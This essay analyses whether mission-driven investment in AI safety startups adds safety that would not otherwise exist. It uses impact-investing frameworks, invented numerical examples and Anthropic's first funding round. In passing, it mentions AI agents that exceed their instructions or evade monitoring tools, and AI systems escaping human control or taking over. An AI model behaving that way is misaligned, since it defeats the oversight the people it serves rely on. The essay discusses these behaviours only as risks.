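# Additionality of mission-driven investment in AI safety startups

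## What it means for an investment to be additional

Mission-driven investors buy stakes in AI safety startups (young for-profit companies that try to make AI systems safer) partly or mainly to reduce the risks from AI. Many of these companies also receive money from ordinary venture capital funds, which choose startups only for their expected financial return. A mission-driven investment is additional to the extent that it produces a safety benefit that would not have occurred without it. The term comes from international development and carbon markets, where someone buying a carbon credit to protect a forest wants to know whether the forest would have survived without the purchase.

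A startup sells a tool for monitoring AI agents and wants to raise $5 million. A large venture fund offers the whole sum. A wealthy engineer who worries about AI offers the same sum at the same price, and the founders take her money because they like her. A year later the tool works, customers use it, and the engineer can truthfully say that she financed it. But if she had stayed out, the founders would have signed with the fund that same week, hired the same people and built the same tool. Her investment mostly changed who owns the shares and what the fund did with the $5 million it kept. This is displacement, which means that one investor takes a place in a round that another would have filled. If the fund and every other investor had declined, her money would have determined whether the company existed at all. Her investment would look the same in both cases. The difference is in the counterfactual,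 meaning what would have happened without her, which nobody can observe.

### How a startup raises money

Startups raise money in rounds, separate occasions on which the company sells shares or a promise of shares. Sparks explains in *Rounds*, a chapter of a handbook for founders, that investors in a priced round buy a fixed portion of the company for a fixed sum. The lead investor commits first, sets the terms for the others, puts in the largest amount and usually takes a board seat. Other investors then fill out the round. For example, a lead might put in $1 million and four others $250,000 each, for $2 million in all. Leads are scarce because many investors tell founders they will join only once somebody else leads, and some funds never lead, so a company can have plenty of willing investors and still be unable to raise a round.

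A company usually raises pre-seed money before it has a product. Venture capital firms typically first take part in the seed round, when they mainly judge the team's promise. By Series A they want some proof, usually a launched product that people clearly want. Series B funds the growth of a business that has worked out how to make money. These labels are used loosely. In *Startup Funding Round Names Are Officially Dead*, Walker (2025) points to a $20 million "pre-seed" and to a $2 billion "seed" for Thinking Machines, an AI company that had no product at the time.

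Much of the earliest money arrives through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which the startup accelerator Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares at the next priced round. The two sides usually negotiate only a valuation cap, which limits the price at which the money turns into shares. Under the version Y Combinator released in 2018, an investor who puts in $500,000 with a $10 million cap will own at least 5% of the company just before the priced round's new money comes in. Y Combinator's *Download the Safe* recommends the form partly because founders can sign with each investor as soon as both are ready. Founders don't need a lead investor, and they can accept one more cheque without turning anyone away if they are willing to sell more of the company, so displacement is less automatic than in a priced round with a fixed size.

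The best figures on amounts come from Carta, whose software many American startups use to track their shareholders. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026) reports $3.19 billion raised through more than 11,500 SAFEs and convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) in the second quarter of 2026, an average of $276,000. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) gives median valuations, including the new money, of $24 million at seed and $78.7 million at Series A for the last quarter of 2025. Investors typically bought 19% to 20% of the company, which implies rounds of very roughly $5 million and $15 million.

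AI companies received more than 60% of the $30.4 billion that startups on Carta raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). That figure covers AI companies of every sort, so it describes the market in which safety startups look for money, not how they fare in it. Dowd reports that in 2025 the top tenth of startups that closed a round raised about half of the cash, while the bottom half shared 14% of it. So an investor could easily meet one founder who has turned down venture funds and another who cannot get a meeting with one.

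### Which companies count as AI safety startups

AI safety startups could sell a wide range of products. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists possible products for different buyers. Developers of the most advanced models might pay for interpretability tools, which help people examine a model's inner workings, or for evaluations and formal verification, the mathematical proof that code does what it should. Companies that build applications on those models might pay for content screening and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Businesses that use AI for critical work might want monitoring, and guardrails that block bad outputs as they occur. The essay also lists audits, certification and insurance. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, by the research organisation Apart, describes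 a similar range and includes protections against risks from future AI.

Alice, an AI security firm, is at the commercial end. It sells protection against attacks, leaks and misuse, and red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. In August 2026 it raised $140 million in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*), and it put its annual recurring revenue at close to $100 million (Alice, 2026). Sequent, a London startup, is at a much earlier stage. Its tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The company raised $2.2 million with backing from Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has long worried about AI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*). Companies that do alignment research, or build software to automate it, and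 have no customers are even further from the commercial end.

Geoff Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, which backs early-stage companies. Its investments include Lucid Computing, whose technology shows where in the world an AI computation is running, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston writes that investors in safety startups "are chasing returns" and that the public benefit follows as a side effect. He also writes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems. Together, these statements are awkward for a fund like his, because ordinary venture capital can do the same job wherever profit is a sufficient motive. A mission-driven investor has much more to add in areas where profit is not enough, provided that a company can survive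 there.

### Brest and Born's framework

Impact investors, who put money into companies for a social or environmental benefit as well as a return, faced the question of additionality well before anyone was founding AI safety startups. In *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2013), Paul Brest and Kelly Born separate the impact of the company, the investor's money, and whatever else the investor brings, and judge each against what would have happened without it.

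Enterprise impact is the social value of what a company makes or does, counting only value that would not have arisen otherwise. Brest and Born give the example of a company that makes bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets are its output, and the outcome that matters is less malaria. But malaria might have fallen because of a vaccination campaign, or the company might only have displaced nets that a government or another business would have supplied. For an AI safety startup, the corresponding quantity is enterprise additionality (V), the safety benefit that would not exist without the company. If the startup sells a guardrail product, the number of copies sold is an output, but V depends on whether fewer AI systems do harm and on what the customers would have bought instead.

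Investment impact is one investor's financial contribution to that value. An investment has impact if it gives the company more capital, or cheaper capital, than it would otherwise have had, and the company can put that capital to use. Brest and Born list six forms this benefit can take, including a lower price and an eye for opportunities that others miss. An investor who accepts a worse deal than the market would can clearly supply something the market does not. They believe that investors who insist on a full market return contribute nothing "that the market wouldn't do anyway" when they buy shares in big public companies, even if the purchase is quite large. Such investors have more room to contribute in small private markets, where others may not know that a company exists or may find the deal too small to repay the cost of investigating it. But they can fail to have impact there too.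 Brest and Born describe an environmentally motivated investor who pushes his way into a clean-tech fund and displaces others who would have filled it, and they see little reason to credit him with any impact. His position is the same as that of the engineer with the monitoring startup.

Nonmonetary impact covers an investor's other contributions, including advice, introductions, a reputation that persuades other investors to look, and a board vote used to protect the company's mission. The same test applies to these. In a later restatement, *The three pathways to impact investing additionality* (2025), Michael Brown, who leads research at Wharton's Impact Investing Research Lab, insists that support counts when it drives impact beyond what a conventional investor would have achieved. Conventional venture funds also help their companies hire, so help with hiring is not additional merely because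 the investor providing it worries about AI.

Investor additionality is the part of a company's safety benefit that would be missing if the investor had stayed out and provided neither money nor help. It does not depend on the investor's motive. Brest and Born observe that investors who cared only about profit contributed to the social benefits of telephone companies in both rich and poor countries. A venture fund with no interest in AI risk can therefore have high investor additionality in a safety startup, and deep concern about that risk does not guarantee any additionality.

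### Why the two parts multiply

Brest and Born state one half of the relation outright: without enterprise impact, neither money nor help can have any. The other half follows from the definition of investor additionality. To a first approximation,

investor additionality = V × the share of V that would be missing without the investor.

The share depends mainly on the chance that the round would have closed anyway, and on any change in its size, timing or terms. Some invented numbers, with V on a scale up to 100, show how the product varies.

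| Company | V | Share missing without the investor | Investor additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent monitoring tool that several funds want to back | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Nearly useless tool that nobody else would fund | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Good tool whose round may or may not close | 40 | 50% | 20 |

An investor achieves roughly nothing by funding either the excellent company or the nearly useless one, and twenty times as much by funding the unspectacular third company. Averaging each company's marks out of 100 on the two counts would reverse the order, giving the first two 50.5 each and the third 45. This mistake is easy to make because a company that scores superbly on one count seems like a good investment.

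The product can also be negative. Brest and Born say the company's harms should be weighed against its benefits, so V is negative if the harms are larger. An investor who rescues such a company's funding round has high influence over a bad result, and it would have been better if that investor had been displaced.

BlueDot Impact's essay for would-be founders shows how one set of facts can push the two factors in opposite directions. BlueDot argues that founders' counterfactual impact is larger than they think, because markets leave gaps open for years. Card-payment software had been available for a long time before Stripe, founded in 2010, made it pleasant for programmers to use. Even if someone else would eventually build the product, BlueDot argues, having it six months earlier could matter a good deal. These points support a high V. But BlueDot also tells founders that venture capital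 is plentiful, and that if one backer loses interest, many others remain for a company with a strong business case. This is good for founders, but for a mission-driven investor the abundance of other backers shrinks the share, and it shrinks more when the business case is stronger.

### Choi's objection

Audrey Choi, who worked in impact investing, questioned the focus on the individual investor's share of the impact. Replying to Brest and Born in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she wrote that many of her colleagues cared more about how to bring about change as broadly and quickly as possible. If a company cuts carbon emissions or creates badly needed jobs on a large scale, it matters much less to her whether a given investment counts as an "actual" impact investment. Pension funds and endowments hold far more money than philanthropists do, and she wanted them to have as many ways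 to invest as possible. Applied to AI, her view would be that a well-funded safety industry is good whoever funds it, and that arguing over credit wastes time.

To decide where to put a limited sum, an investor needs to know how much good that particular sum would do in each place, rather than how much good is done there in total. Brest and Born give the example of a clinic that would pay 8% in the market and asks an investor for a one-year loan of $10,000 at 3%. The investor gives up $500 of interest, which is in effect a $500 gift. He should therefore ask, as a donor would, how much good the $500 does at the clinic and whether it would do more elsewhere. In their companion example, a $500 donation pays for 20 vaccinations at $25 each. If each is worth $100 to society, the gift yields $2,000 of benefit. If each were worth only $30, a donor who also cared about clean water might well move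 the money there.

Choi concedes much of this, and calls the counterfactual question "particularly relevant" for philanthropists who might invest money that would otherwise go to grants. So how much the question matters depends on how the money would otherwise have been used. A pension fund that moves from one market-rate holding to another gives up little, so it matters less if the new investment has little effect. A funder who buys startup shares with money set aside for AI safety research gives up research that the money would have funded, at least until the shares can be sold.

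Choi also makes an argument that fits within the counterfactual test. She writes that sound businesses do not get money automatically, or the venture capital industry would have no reason to exist, and that impact investors can find such businesses early and introduce them to conventional capital. This implies that the share of funding that would otherwise be missing is often larger than sceptics suppose, which may well be right for a field that few funds search. The argument is weaker for AI in 2026, when AI companies raise most of the venture money on Carta, though a research company without customers may still go unnoticed. If an early cheque brings in investors who would have stayed away, their money counts towards the first investor's marginal effect, so the test can already account for the wider change Choi cares about.

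Brian Trelstad, who also responded in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, thought that Brest and Born focused too narrowly on individual investments. He wanted to know how an investor could sustain many of them. Below-market terms, unusual amounts of help and careful measurement of results all cost money, and few investors, if any, can offer all three and remain solvent. An investor therefore has to choose which startups get below-market capital, and the choice depends on how much each would lose without it.

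## Whether the company adds safety that would not otherwise exist

An investor who can back only a few startups needs to estimate V for each one. In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Brest and Born call enterprise impact "devilishly difficult to ascertain", even for products such as bed nets, which researchers can test in randomised trials. Nobody can run such a trial on a company that might help prevent a catastrophe. But an investor can break V into smaller questions and make a rough guess at each, which at least shows where the estimate is weakest.

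### The components of V

Suppose the startup with the monitoring tool for AI agents expects customers to use it for two years, until newer AI systems make it obsolete. The points below are invented and use the same scale as the earlier table.

The investor has to judge whether the product reduces a risk that matters. The tool stops some agents before they leak data or damage a customer's systems, which the investor values at 4 points a month, or 96 over two years. A tool that only caught rude replies might sell just as well but score close to zero. Sales are a poor guide to safety value because customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, while the worst risks from AI fall mostly on other people.

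The safety a startup adds depends on whether somebody else would have done the same work, and how much later. A rival firm, an AI laboratory's own safety team or a nonprofit might have built a similar tool. Suppose a rival would have arrived six months later and served three-quarters of the customers equally well. For the first six months, all 4 points a month depend on the startup, which makes 24 points. For the other eighteen months, only 1 point a month does, which makes 18. The startup therefore adds 42 of the 96 points, and the other 54 would have happened anyway.

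The investor considers whom the company hired away from other safety work. Hiring an engineer who would otherwise have written advertising software does not reduce safety work elsewhere. But if, for example, four of the startup's engineers came from safety nonprofits that can replace them only with less experienced people, the investor would subtract 10 points.

The company may also speed up AI capabilities. A business that trusts its monitoring will give AI agents more work and pay their developers more, and the developers will spend some of that money on stronger models. The startup's discoveries about why agents fail could also help developers build more capable ones. The investor subtracts 7 points for these effects.

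| Component | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrival | 6 months at 4 points | +24 |
| Customers the rival would not have served as well | 18 months at 1 point | +18 |
| People hired from other safety work | 4 engineers, imperfectly replaced | −10 |
| Faster AI capabilities | More use of agents, more revenue for developers | −7 |
| V | | +25 |

If the capability effect were −40 instead of −7, V would be −8, and the world would be better off without the company even though its product works and its customers are safer. V reaches zero when the capability effect is −32. V also drops sharply, to 7.5, if the tool has only an even chance of working, because the benefits and the capability effect both halve but the engineers have left their old jobs either way.

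Brest and Born describe two effects on other companies that could change the total. An enterprise with subsidised capital may displace ordinary businesses. If a mission-funded startup undercuts a rival that would have made a better tool, it has made customers less safe. A subsidised enterprise may also help later companies, as when a pilot project in drip irrigation creates demand among farmers and builds up suppliers that those companies can use. Similarly, a monitoring startup that persuades banks to budget for monitoring could bring its rivals into the market sooner, and V should include the benefit of their tools arriving early.

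### Mawby and Landes on gaps in the market

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes wrote the BlueDot Impact essay for would-be founders. Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes helped start BlueDot's incubator, so both have an interest in persuading people to found startups. Their argument about gaps in the market is mostly about how long a rival takes to arrive. Besides Stripe, they point to Slack, which launched in 2013 although people had been sending messages online since the 1980s. They say such delays happen partly because markets are bad at valuing products that do not exist yet. If the monitoring startup's rival needed the full two years to arrive, all 96 points would depend on the startup and V would rise from 25 to 79.

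Stripe and Slack are weak evidence for a delay of that length. Mawby and Landes picked them because the gap lasted and the company succeeded, and a gap that several teams filled at once would not have made a good example. Both companies also improved on products that customers could already buy, so without them the world would have lost only the improvement. Investors are now putting far more money into AI than they put into payment software in 2010, which should shorten the delay wherever customers are willing to pay. The argument for a long delay is more convincing for products whose buyers are hard to find, although a company selling those may not survive.

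Mawby and Landes make a stronger argument about the laboratories' own teams. A card payment passes through the shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network before it reaches the bank. The bank releases the money, so in principle it could do all the fraud prevention, but some fraud is easier to catch earlier. A request to an AI application likewise passes through content filters, routing software and monitoring, much of it outside the laboratory that made the model. A laboratory's safety team has little access to what an agent does inside a hospital's or a bank's systems, so it is unlikely to replace a startup that works there. It could much more easily replace a startup that tests models before release.

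Some defenders of companies that keep their research secret argue that the research would otherwise not exist. They acknowledge that this assumes startups bring new people into AI safety instead of moving them from nonprofits. Startups can offer shares, which nonprofits cannot. This may attract engineers who would never have applied to a nonprofit, but it may also attract nonprofits' staff.

### Mission drift and faster racing

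One reader of the essay objected that AI safety companies have a very bad record of keeping to their mission and almost always end up making things worse. The reply was that Anthropic is the strongest example, and that there are too few others to establish a pattern. That is fair, but having few examples does not show that drift is rare, and the essay accepts that many startups with a strong safety thesis will move into capabilities work or faster-growing neighbouring markets. Mawby and Landes even welcome some drift, because a founder whose first product finds no buyers has learned that it was the wrong product. But buyers can only tell a founder what they want for themselves. Suppose the monitoring startup has a one in four chance of becoming a company that builds agents, with a V of −60. Its expected V then falls from 25 to just under 4.

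Another objection applies even to a company that never drifts from its mission. On this view, misbehaving AI is one of the main things slowing AI development, so a laboratory with a better alignment technique will race harder and end up with the same risk as before. The reply was that laboratories race for money, for national security, and out of a general bias towards building things, so access to alignment research makes little difference to how hard they race. Fewer obvious mistakes by AI might make it slightly harder to win public support for a pause, but the overall effect would be small.

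This reply explains why laboratories race, but the objection is about how fast they can go. Even a laboratory that cares only about money has a reason to hold back a model its customers cannot trust, and a technique that makes the model trustworthy enough to sell removes that reason. If faster development cancelled half of the monitoring startup's 42 points of benefit, V would fall to 4, and if it cancelled all of them, V would fall to −17. How much a product speeds up development presumably depends on what it does. A bank's tool for catching hijacked agents has little effect on when a laboratory releases its next model, but a training method that stops the model from deceiving its users could affect the release date a great deal.

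The essay's defence also included an estimate that AI capabilities receive about 250 times as much funding as AI safety. The argument was that, given this gap, funders should look for work that could be strongly positive and worry less about ruling out harm. Although the ratio suggests that any one safety startup adds only a tiny fraction to capability progress, a tiny fraction of an enormous harm can still be larger than 42 points, so the ratio cannot determine whether V is positive or negative.

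### What a gain of months could be worth

The invented example values every month of earlier arrival equally. Mawby and Landes suggest that six months could decide whether any safety products are on the market when unsafe AI comes into wide use. Whether they are right depends on how fast AI is advancing and when the danger is greatest.

Forecasts of AI timelines became much shorter in late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They define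 this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

At twice the historical pace, six months bring as much progress as a year used to, or as much as about eight to eighteen months did across METR's range. A startup that arrives six months before its rival protects its customers through much more change than it would have a few years ago, but its tool also goes out of date sooner. If customers could use the monitoring tool for only one year instead of two and the costs stayed the same, the startup would add 30 points of benefit instead of 42, and V would fall to 13.

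The timing matters even more if most of the danger comes at one moment, for instance when AI systems first become able to escape human control. Suppose the startup needs nine months to finish its tool and the rival needs fifteen. The value of the lead then depends on the chance that the moment falls between months nine and fifteen, when only the startup's tool is ready. Before then neither tool is ready, and afterward both are, so the lead makes little difference unless the extra experience has made the startup's tool better. The chance is one in eight for someone who spreads the possibilities evenly over four years, one in three for someone who spreads them evenly over eighteen months, and zero for someone who is certain that the moment will come within nine months. Shorter forecasts therefore make an early start more valuable, until they become so short that a new company can't finish its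 tool in time.

Well-informed people disagree about which of these situations the world is in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and many others remain sceptical. Christiano concludes that developers should pause, and on his dates a tool that takes nine months to build might well arrive too late. Individual forecasters also revise their dates by more than the six months at issue. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. An investor can reasonably believe that a few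 months matter a lot, but any precise value she gives them may be out of date by the next quarter.

She also has to apply the same value to the capability effect. If a month of preparation is very valuable because dangerous systems are close, then bringing those systems even a few days closer does great harm to everyone, while the startup's early arrival mainly protects its own customers. Short forecasts therefore enlarge both the positive and negative parts of V.

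### Anthropic's first funding round

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A led by Jaan Tallinn. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The company called itself "an AI safety and research company" and planned to spend the money on large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also described the goal as research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". So the money paid for both safety and capability research, often in the same experiments.

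Tallinn was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he also worried at the time that creating another strong competitor could speed everyone up. He called this "proliferation" in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He did not take a board seat himself, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries.

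People who think Anthropic has done more good than harm can point to its conduct. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that it was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen. He credited it with developing Constitutional AI, which constrains a model with written principles, and with holding back its chatbot Claude while it dealt with safety concerns. Mawby and Landes's side of the discussion added that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan contributed to the debate over how to slow AI down by publishing the company's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan argued that limiting pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. An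 outside critic could make the same argument but would not have had such data to publish.

The case against Anthropic is mainly that it speeds up AI development. Even according to the same defence of safety startups, the company is now clearly accelerating the frontier, and METR's estimate of doubled progress is about Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying that its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn, who had hoped to steer AI companies by investing in them, said then that "Plan A failed". By December 2026, Dina reports, he wanted a halt to all AI training because AI is helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". Some critics also discount the industry's calls for rules, which they see as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead.

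None of this gives V directly, because V is the difference between the actual world and one without Anthropic. In that world, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and done some of the same safety and capability research there. The hardest thing to estimate is how much faster other laboratories moved because they had one more serious competitor. The benefits and harms are also both very large, so a small error in either could change the sign of V. If an investor put the benefits at 500 points and the harms at 450, she would get a V of +50, but if the harms were actually an eighth larger, V would be negative.

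People disagree about Tallinn's part as well. Semafor reports that he contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article on how the stake made Tallinn a billionaire, reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Some critics believe that Anthropic would have had a harder start if Tallinn and Moskovitz had both refused. Tallinn thinks the founders could have raised as much from venture capital, perhaps at a better price, though investors who shared their concerns may have helped them recruit. The round mattered to Anthropic, which needed a lot of computing power before it had anything to sell. But if Tallinn is right that others would have funded it, he deserves little of the credit or blame for what the company became.

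## What changes when a mission-driven investor joins a funding round

Tallinn believes Anthropic could have raised as much from venture capital. This is a guess about the closing probability (p), the chance that a round would have closed without the mission-driven investor. Even when p is high, the investor may add something, because the company could be worse off if the round closed without them.

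### How the round could have gone without her

Suppose a startup is building software that shuts down AI agents when they exceed their instructions. Its V is 100 points, spread evenly over the 25 months until newer AI makes the software obsolete. The startup wants to raise $5 million. A mission-driven investor offers $1.5 million of that and is willing to lead the round.

Without the mission-driven investor, the round might never close, because nobody else will lead it. The founders would then take other jobs, and the world would lose all 100 points. An older company with paying customers might survive a failed round, in which case the loss would be smaller than V.

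The round might also close at $3.5 million, especially if the company is raising money on SAFEs. The smaller round would do no harm if the founders couldn't find good engineers to hire with the extra money, but the investor guesses that the average loss would be 9 points.

The founders might instead find another lead investor after four more months of pitching. The software would become obsolete on the same date either way, so the delay would lose four months of benefit, or 16 points.

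Another investor might have supplied the same money on time but demanded 25% of the company instead of 20%. That would make the founders poorer but change the product very little. Terms about control matter more. For example, the other investor might have used a board seat to push the company into building agents. She puts the average loss from worse terms at 2 points.

Finally, the round might be oversubscribed, meaning investors have offered more than the founders want to take. If the founders have offers of $9 million for a $5 million round, another investor would have taken the mission-driven investor's place, so her money adds nothing. She could even leave the company worse off if the investor she displaced would have introduced it to customers she doesn't know.

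| The round without her | Chance | Points lost | Chance × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never closes | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Closes $1.5 million smaller | 20% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Closes four months later | 15% | 16 | 2.4 |
| Closes on worse terms | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| Closes unchanged | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 14.5 |

The round closes in some form in 90% of cases, so p is 0.9. Across those cases her presence is worth 5 points on average. If D is the benefit of any improvement to a round that would have closed anyway, then

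expected additional benefit = (1 − p) × V + p × D.

With V = 100, D = 5 and p = 0.9, this gives 10 + 4.5 = 14.5. If p is 0.4, it gives 60 + 2 = 62.

### Why p matters so much

In this example, each ten-percentage-point increase in p reduces the benefit by 9.5 points. An investor who is unsure whether p is 0.9 or 0.4 therefore gains more from calling a few other funds than from refining her estimate of D. A company with a quarter of the V and no D would yield 15 points at p = 0.4, slightly more than the better company yields at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99, the better company yields just under 6 points, about 5 of them from D, so an investor who joins a popular round has to justify her investment by what she improves.

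John Halstead, then head of applied research at the charity Founders Pledge, reached a similar conclusion about impact investing in general. In his 2019 talk *Is impact investing impactful?*, he recommended companies "on the brink of financial viability", where the funding affects whether the company survives. He also wanted them to produce benefits that their customers don't pay for, as any safety product that protects outsiders does.

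However, a low p can be evidence that V is low. The first term of the formula covers only the cases in which every other investor turned the company down, and they may have had good reasons. Perhaps they learned from the startup's test customers that agents easily evade the software. If those refusals would lower the investor's estimate of V from 100 to 40, then at p = 0.4 her expected benefit is 26 instead of 62. She should worry less if the others declined because the market was too small, since a product with few buyers can still prevent a serious accident.

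The figures for different investors cannot be added together either. If a round needs both a lead with $3 million and a second investor with $2 million, and nobody can replace either of them, then the company's whole benefit, V, depends on each. V is the right figure for each to use when deciding whether to invest, but adding the two figures would count the company's benefit twice.

### Where the displaced money goes

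For the shutdown startup, there is a 70% chance that the round would have closed without the mission-driven investor, whether later, on worse terms or unchanged. In those cases, the investor displaces $1.5 million of someone else's money. That money can still be invested elsewhere, and a venture fund normally has to invest what it has raised within a few years. A full estimate of the investor's impact therefore adds 0.7 times the safety value of whatever that money funds next.

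If the fund backs another safety company, the first investor's total rises, but by less than that company's V, because its round might have closed without the fund. If the second company has a V of 50 and its round had a 0.8 probability of closing without the fund, the company gains 10 points from the fund's arrival. This adds 7 to the first investor's total, bringing it to 21.5. The fund may in turn displace another investor from the second round, and the chain continues until the money reaches a company that would otherwise have gone without.

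If the displaced fund puts its money into an unrelated startup, such as one that makes restaurant booking software, the total stays at 14.5. This is a reasonable default for a fund that invests in everything, but less so for a fund that buys only AI companies, which might put the money into an AI developer. Suppose the developer is small, would do 100 points of harm, and has a 20% chance of failing to raise its round without the fund. The displaced money then does 20 points of expected harm, and the investor's total falls to 0.5. But if the fund adds $1.5 million to a developer that already has billions, the expected harm is close to zero, because the developer would have raised the money anyway.

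If the displaced money instead belongs to another mission-driven investor, he is likely to look for another safety company. If he finds one where his money is worth 30 points, the first investor's total rises to 35.5. But that gain isn't a reason for her to join the round, because if she had stepped aside, he would have funded the shutdown startup and she could have funded the other company. Together they would have achieved about the same, unless one of them is better suited to one of the companies.

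Two such investors can also mislead each other. If each knows that the other would step in, each correctly puts p at 1 and concludes that she adds nothing. If both act on this, the company gets no money. They would do better to ask what happens if both stay out, and then agree on who invests. Tallinn has accepted that this kind of criticism of his AI investments is fair, because in practice his policy has tended to match Moskovitz's. Even if one of them could not have stopped Anthropic by refusing alone, both refusing might have had a larger effect.

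Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups when he told Semafor in 2023, "I want to displace money that doesn't care". Any benefit from this displacement is part of D in the formula, and depends on whether a shareholder who cares can change what the company does, which Tallinn by then doubted. The displaced money also remains available to the next AI company. Tallinn's broader policy has been to spend the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, which could do good even at p = 1. But an equally profitable investment in anything else would pay for the same grants.

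### Caring about a portfolio and caring about the total

Some investors want to own shares in companies that do good, while others want more good to happen. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Brest, Gilson and Wolfson call investors of the first kind value-aligned, and say that they only have to examine their own values and check whether a company's behaviour matches them. An investor who wants to create social value has to make a company do more than it otherwise would, which is much harder.

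The difference affects which companies an investor chooses. Suppose she can fund either the shutdown startup, with V = 100 and p = 0.9, or a research company with V = 60 and p = 0.2, and D is zero for both. The shutdown startup is better if she compares what she will own (100 versus 60), but the research company has the larger total effect (48 versus 10).

*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models what happens when many investors compete to own socially valuable companies. It identifies strategies that produce both more impact and higher financial returns than the most common forms of social investing. For example, three mission-driven investors competing for the shutdown startup may pay $5 million for 15% of it when a venture fund would have paid the same for 20%. They have then overpaid for a company that didn't need them. An investor who funds a neglected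 company instead can get a better price and do more good. Her returns are higher than those of the other mission-driven investors, but they may not match those of an ordinary venture fund.

Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. For example, a safety startup that depends on $5 million from mission-driven investors could improve its product and add 10 points to its V, or it could find a way to charge customers enough to attract ordinary venture capital. The second choice would free the $5 million to fund another company. If that company has a V of 30 and nobody else would fund it, becoming more profitable would add 30 points, three times as much as improving the product.

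Some evidence suggests that impact investors often don't fund companies that other investors would turn down. *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) found limited support for the claim that they fund companies that could not have attracted traditional private money. Its data cover impact investing in general, not AI safety.

### Oehmke and Opp on when the two kinds of capital help each other

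*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) shows that mission-driven and ordinary capital can make each other more useful, although displacement suggests that they are rivals. In the paper's model, a founder with limited wealth chooses between a dirty production method and a clean one that costs more. Ordinary investors have unlimited money and fund whatever breaks even. A socially responsible fund also cares about the harm that production causes.

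A mission-driven fund's effect depends on how it counts harm. A fund with what Oehmke and Opp call a narrow mandate counts the harm done by companies it owns, so it can keep that count low by buying only clean companies. Those companies would have been clean anyway, and dirty ones get their money from ordinary investors, so the fund changes nothing, though it loses no money. A fund with an impact mandate compares the harm a company does with the harm it would have done without the fund, which gives the fund a reason to pay a dirty company to change.

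This example uses invented numbers that satisfy the model's conditions. A founder has $1 million and wants to build AI agents. Each unit of the business costs $1 million if she builds carelessly and $1.05 million if she builds carefully, and brings in $1.3 million on average either way. She can promise investors only $0.8 million of that, because she would stop working hard if she kept less than $0.5 million for herself. Building carelessly does $0.2 million of harm per unit to other people, which building carefully avoids.

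| | Units built | Total cost | Investors put in | Investors get back | Founder's profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, ordinary investors only | 5 | $5.00m | $4.00m | $4.00m | $1.50m | $1m |
| Careful, ordinary investors only | 4 | $4.20m | $3.20m | $3.20m | $1.00m | 0 |
| Careful, with the fund | 5 | $5.25m | $4.25m | $4.00m | $1.50m | 0 |

If only ordinary investors fund the startup, the founder builds carelessly because that earns her $0.5 million more. The fund can change her mind by making it possible to build a careful business of five units. Investors as a group then expect to lose $250,000. Ordinary investors won't accept any of that loss, so the fund bears all of it and prevents $1 million of harm. The investment is worthwhile for any fund that values a dollar of avoided harm at more than 25 cents.

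The business is now larger than the careful one that ordinary investors would have financed. Oehmke and Opp prove that it is also larger than the one the fund would have financed alone, as long as a shortage of money limits the careful business in both cases. This is because ordinary investors make a large careless business possible, and the fund will pay more to prevent a large harm than a small one. If a government taxed careless work by the full amount of its harm, the founder would build carefully without the fund. But she would build only four units, and the fund would not help her build the fifth because there would be no harm to prevent.

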